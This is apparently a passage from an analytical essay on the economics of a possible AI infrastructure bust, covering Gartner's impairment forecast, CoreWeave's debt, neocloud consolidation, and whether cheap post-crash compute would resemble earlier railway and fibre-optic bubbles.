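Companies that rent out chips would lose business in any case. Gartner forecast in August 2026 that spending on rented AI computing that year would total $23.3 billion for running models and $19 billion for training them. If all training stopped, these companies would lose 45% of that market.

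### Gartner's warning

In October the research firm Gartner (2026) warned that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could face impairment by the end of 2030 if companies kept investing at their current pace. An asset is impaired when it will earn too little to justify its value in the owner's accounts, and the owner must then write that value down. Gartner calculates that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced investment, financing costs and a 12% return on capital.

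IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026) reports that Gartner expects AI data centres to bring in at most $3.6 trillion, or 42% of what they need. UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion AI investment gap by 2030*, which relays a Fortune report, puts total AI revenue at $4.4 trillion and the share that will pay for data centres and chips at no more than 30%. That comes to at most $1.3 trillion, so the two revenue figures must measure different things.

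The warning assumes that companies invest about $1 trillion in 2026 and $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. If they held spending at the 2026 level, they would invest $4 trillion over those four years, a third less than the warning assumes. A gentle levelling-off would therefore prevent some of the losses, and a longer boom would add to them. Gartner doesn't expect companies to hold back soon. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that in November Gartner forecast a 53% rise in AI infrastructure spending in 2027, using a broader definition of that spending than the warning does.

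John Lovelock, Gartner's chief forecaster, believes the industry already has more computing capacity than demand, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy*. This is hard to reconcile with the large cloud companies' reports that customers are ordering more capacity in advance. The article also reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 140% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. But revenue growing 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple in a year. Gartner's revenue forecast could easily prove too low, and the size of the write-downs depends on that forecast.

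Gartner also predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds, the specialised companies that rent out AI chips, will stop operating independently by 2030. It expects the market for rented AI computing to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, too slowly for most neoclouds to recover the cost of their chips before better ones arrive. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026) reports that many hope to survive by also selling a full range of software and services, but that Gartner's Will Sommer thinks the market has no room for them all. Gartner sounded much more optimistic in June 2026, when it forecast that neoclouds would take 20% of a $267 billion market by 2030. Both forecasts could come true if a few survivors bought up the rest.

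### Who would bear the losses

The largest technology companies have borrowed heavily, but they can repay the debt from their older businesses. Goldman Sachs estimates that they have issued $296 billion of debt in 2026 and will issue $440 billion in 2027, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*, which relays CNBC. Bank of America expects all AI-related borrowing to rise to $685 billion in 2027 and then fall to $531 billion in 2028. If data centres earn less than expected, these companies' shareholders would bear most of the losses.

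Lenders to the neoclouds are much more exposed. CoreWeave's revenue rose 168% over the year to $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave bond purchase* (2026). But Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026) reports that it earned only $207 million from operations that quarter, while interest cost it $846 million. It owes $41.6 billion of recourse debt, for which lenders can pursue the company itself, and $5.2 billion of non-recourse debt, for which they can claim only particular assets. By mid-October one of its bonds had fallen to 75 cents on the dollar.

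Investors who insure CoreWeave's debt against default for five years were then paying 11.3% of the insured amount each year. If they expect to recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, this price implies a yearly default risk of 0.113 / 0.6, or 19%, and a risk over five years of

1 − e^(−0.19 × 5) = 61%

The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for bearing uncertainty. Bettors on Polymarket put the chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%.

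CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, replied that the company's signed contracts more than cover its debts, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Tumble After Gartner Forecasts 80% Of Neocloud Market*. But contracts protect lenders only if the customers can pay, and AI developers still depend partly on investors' money. ABC Money reports that CoreWeave can no longer borrow cheaply without collateral, so it plans to raise about $9 billion in advance payments from customers. If CoreWeave failed, those customers could lose money too.

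Private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banks and the public bond market, would take some of the losses. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes a Reuters report on these funds' growing role in paying for AI infrastructure. But neoclouds account for only about 8% of AI capital spending, by UBS's estimate, so the whole industry would crash only if the largest companies also cut back.

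### What would happen to the chips

A data centre keeps running after a write-down or a bankruptcy. In a bankruptcy, the creditors take it over or sell it, and the new owner, who paid less for it, can charge less. Nesov's figure of $49,000 for each H100 and its share of the site comes to about $1.40 an hour over four years. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs 11 cents an hour. Staff and repairs cost more, but in a glut an owner would accept far less than $1.40, because any price above the running costs earns more than leaving the chip idle.

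If computing rents fell to a fifth, a researcher with a fixed budget could rent five times as much computing, a gain equal to 4.8 years of hardware progress at 1.4x a year. University groups and small companies would benefit most because they lack computing. Researchers who no longer had to support the next product could also try unfashionable ideas, and a new method could spread quickly on chips already in place. But many researchers would also lose their jobs in a crash, and a dozen data centers left by bankrupt companies in different places would be a poor substitute for the single large connected system that a frontier training run needs.

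If spending on AI chips crashed, compute would be cheap for about three years. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so most of the capacity in use is new. If that growth continued until the crash, companies then bought no more chips, and every chip lasted five years, total capacity would fall by only 5% after two years and 15% after three, but by 39% after four and 100% after five. If spending levelled off gently instead, companies would keep replacing old chips, so there would be neither a glut nor a collapse in capacity.

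### Railways, fibre and chips

Investors have lost money on useful infrastructure before. Mint reports that John Turner, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, calls such episodes "useful bubbles", because they build something valuable even if the investors never profit. His examples are nineteenth-century railways and the dot-com boom. Many American railway companies went bankrupt after the panic of 1893, but trains kept running on their tracks. Global Crossing, which had laid fibre-optic cables under the oceans, went bankrupt in 2002, and its network stayed in use under new owners.

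Those investments could sit unused until customers arrived. A fibre-optic cable still worked after ten idle years, and engineers could increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at its ends. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and the longer-lasting parts of an H100 site (land, buildings, power and cooling) make up only about a tenth of its cost, by Nesov's figures.

The comparison would improve somewhat if hardware progress slowed. A four-year-old chip does about a quarter as much computation per dollar as a new one if price-performance grows 1.4x a year, but about half as much if it grows 1.2x. With slower progress, owners could keep their chips longer and have more time to earn back what they paid.

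Trained models may be AI's closest equivalent to railway track. Their weights never wear out, and anyone can copy those of an open model at almost no cost. Models become outdated only as better ones appear, which would happen more slowly in a long plateau than it does today.
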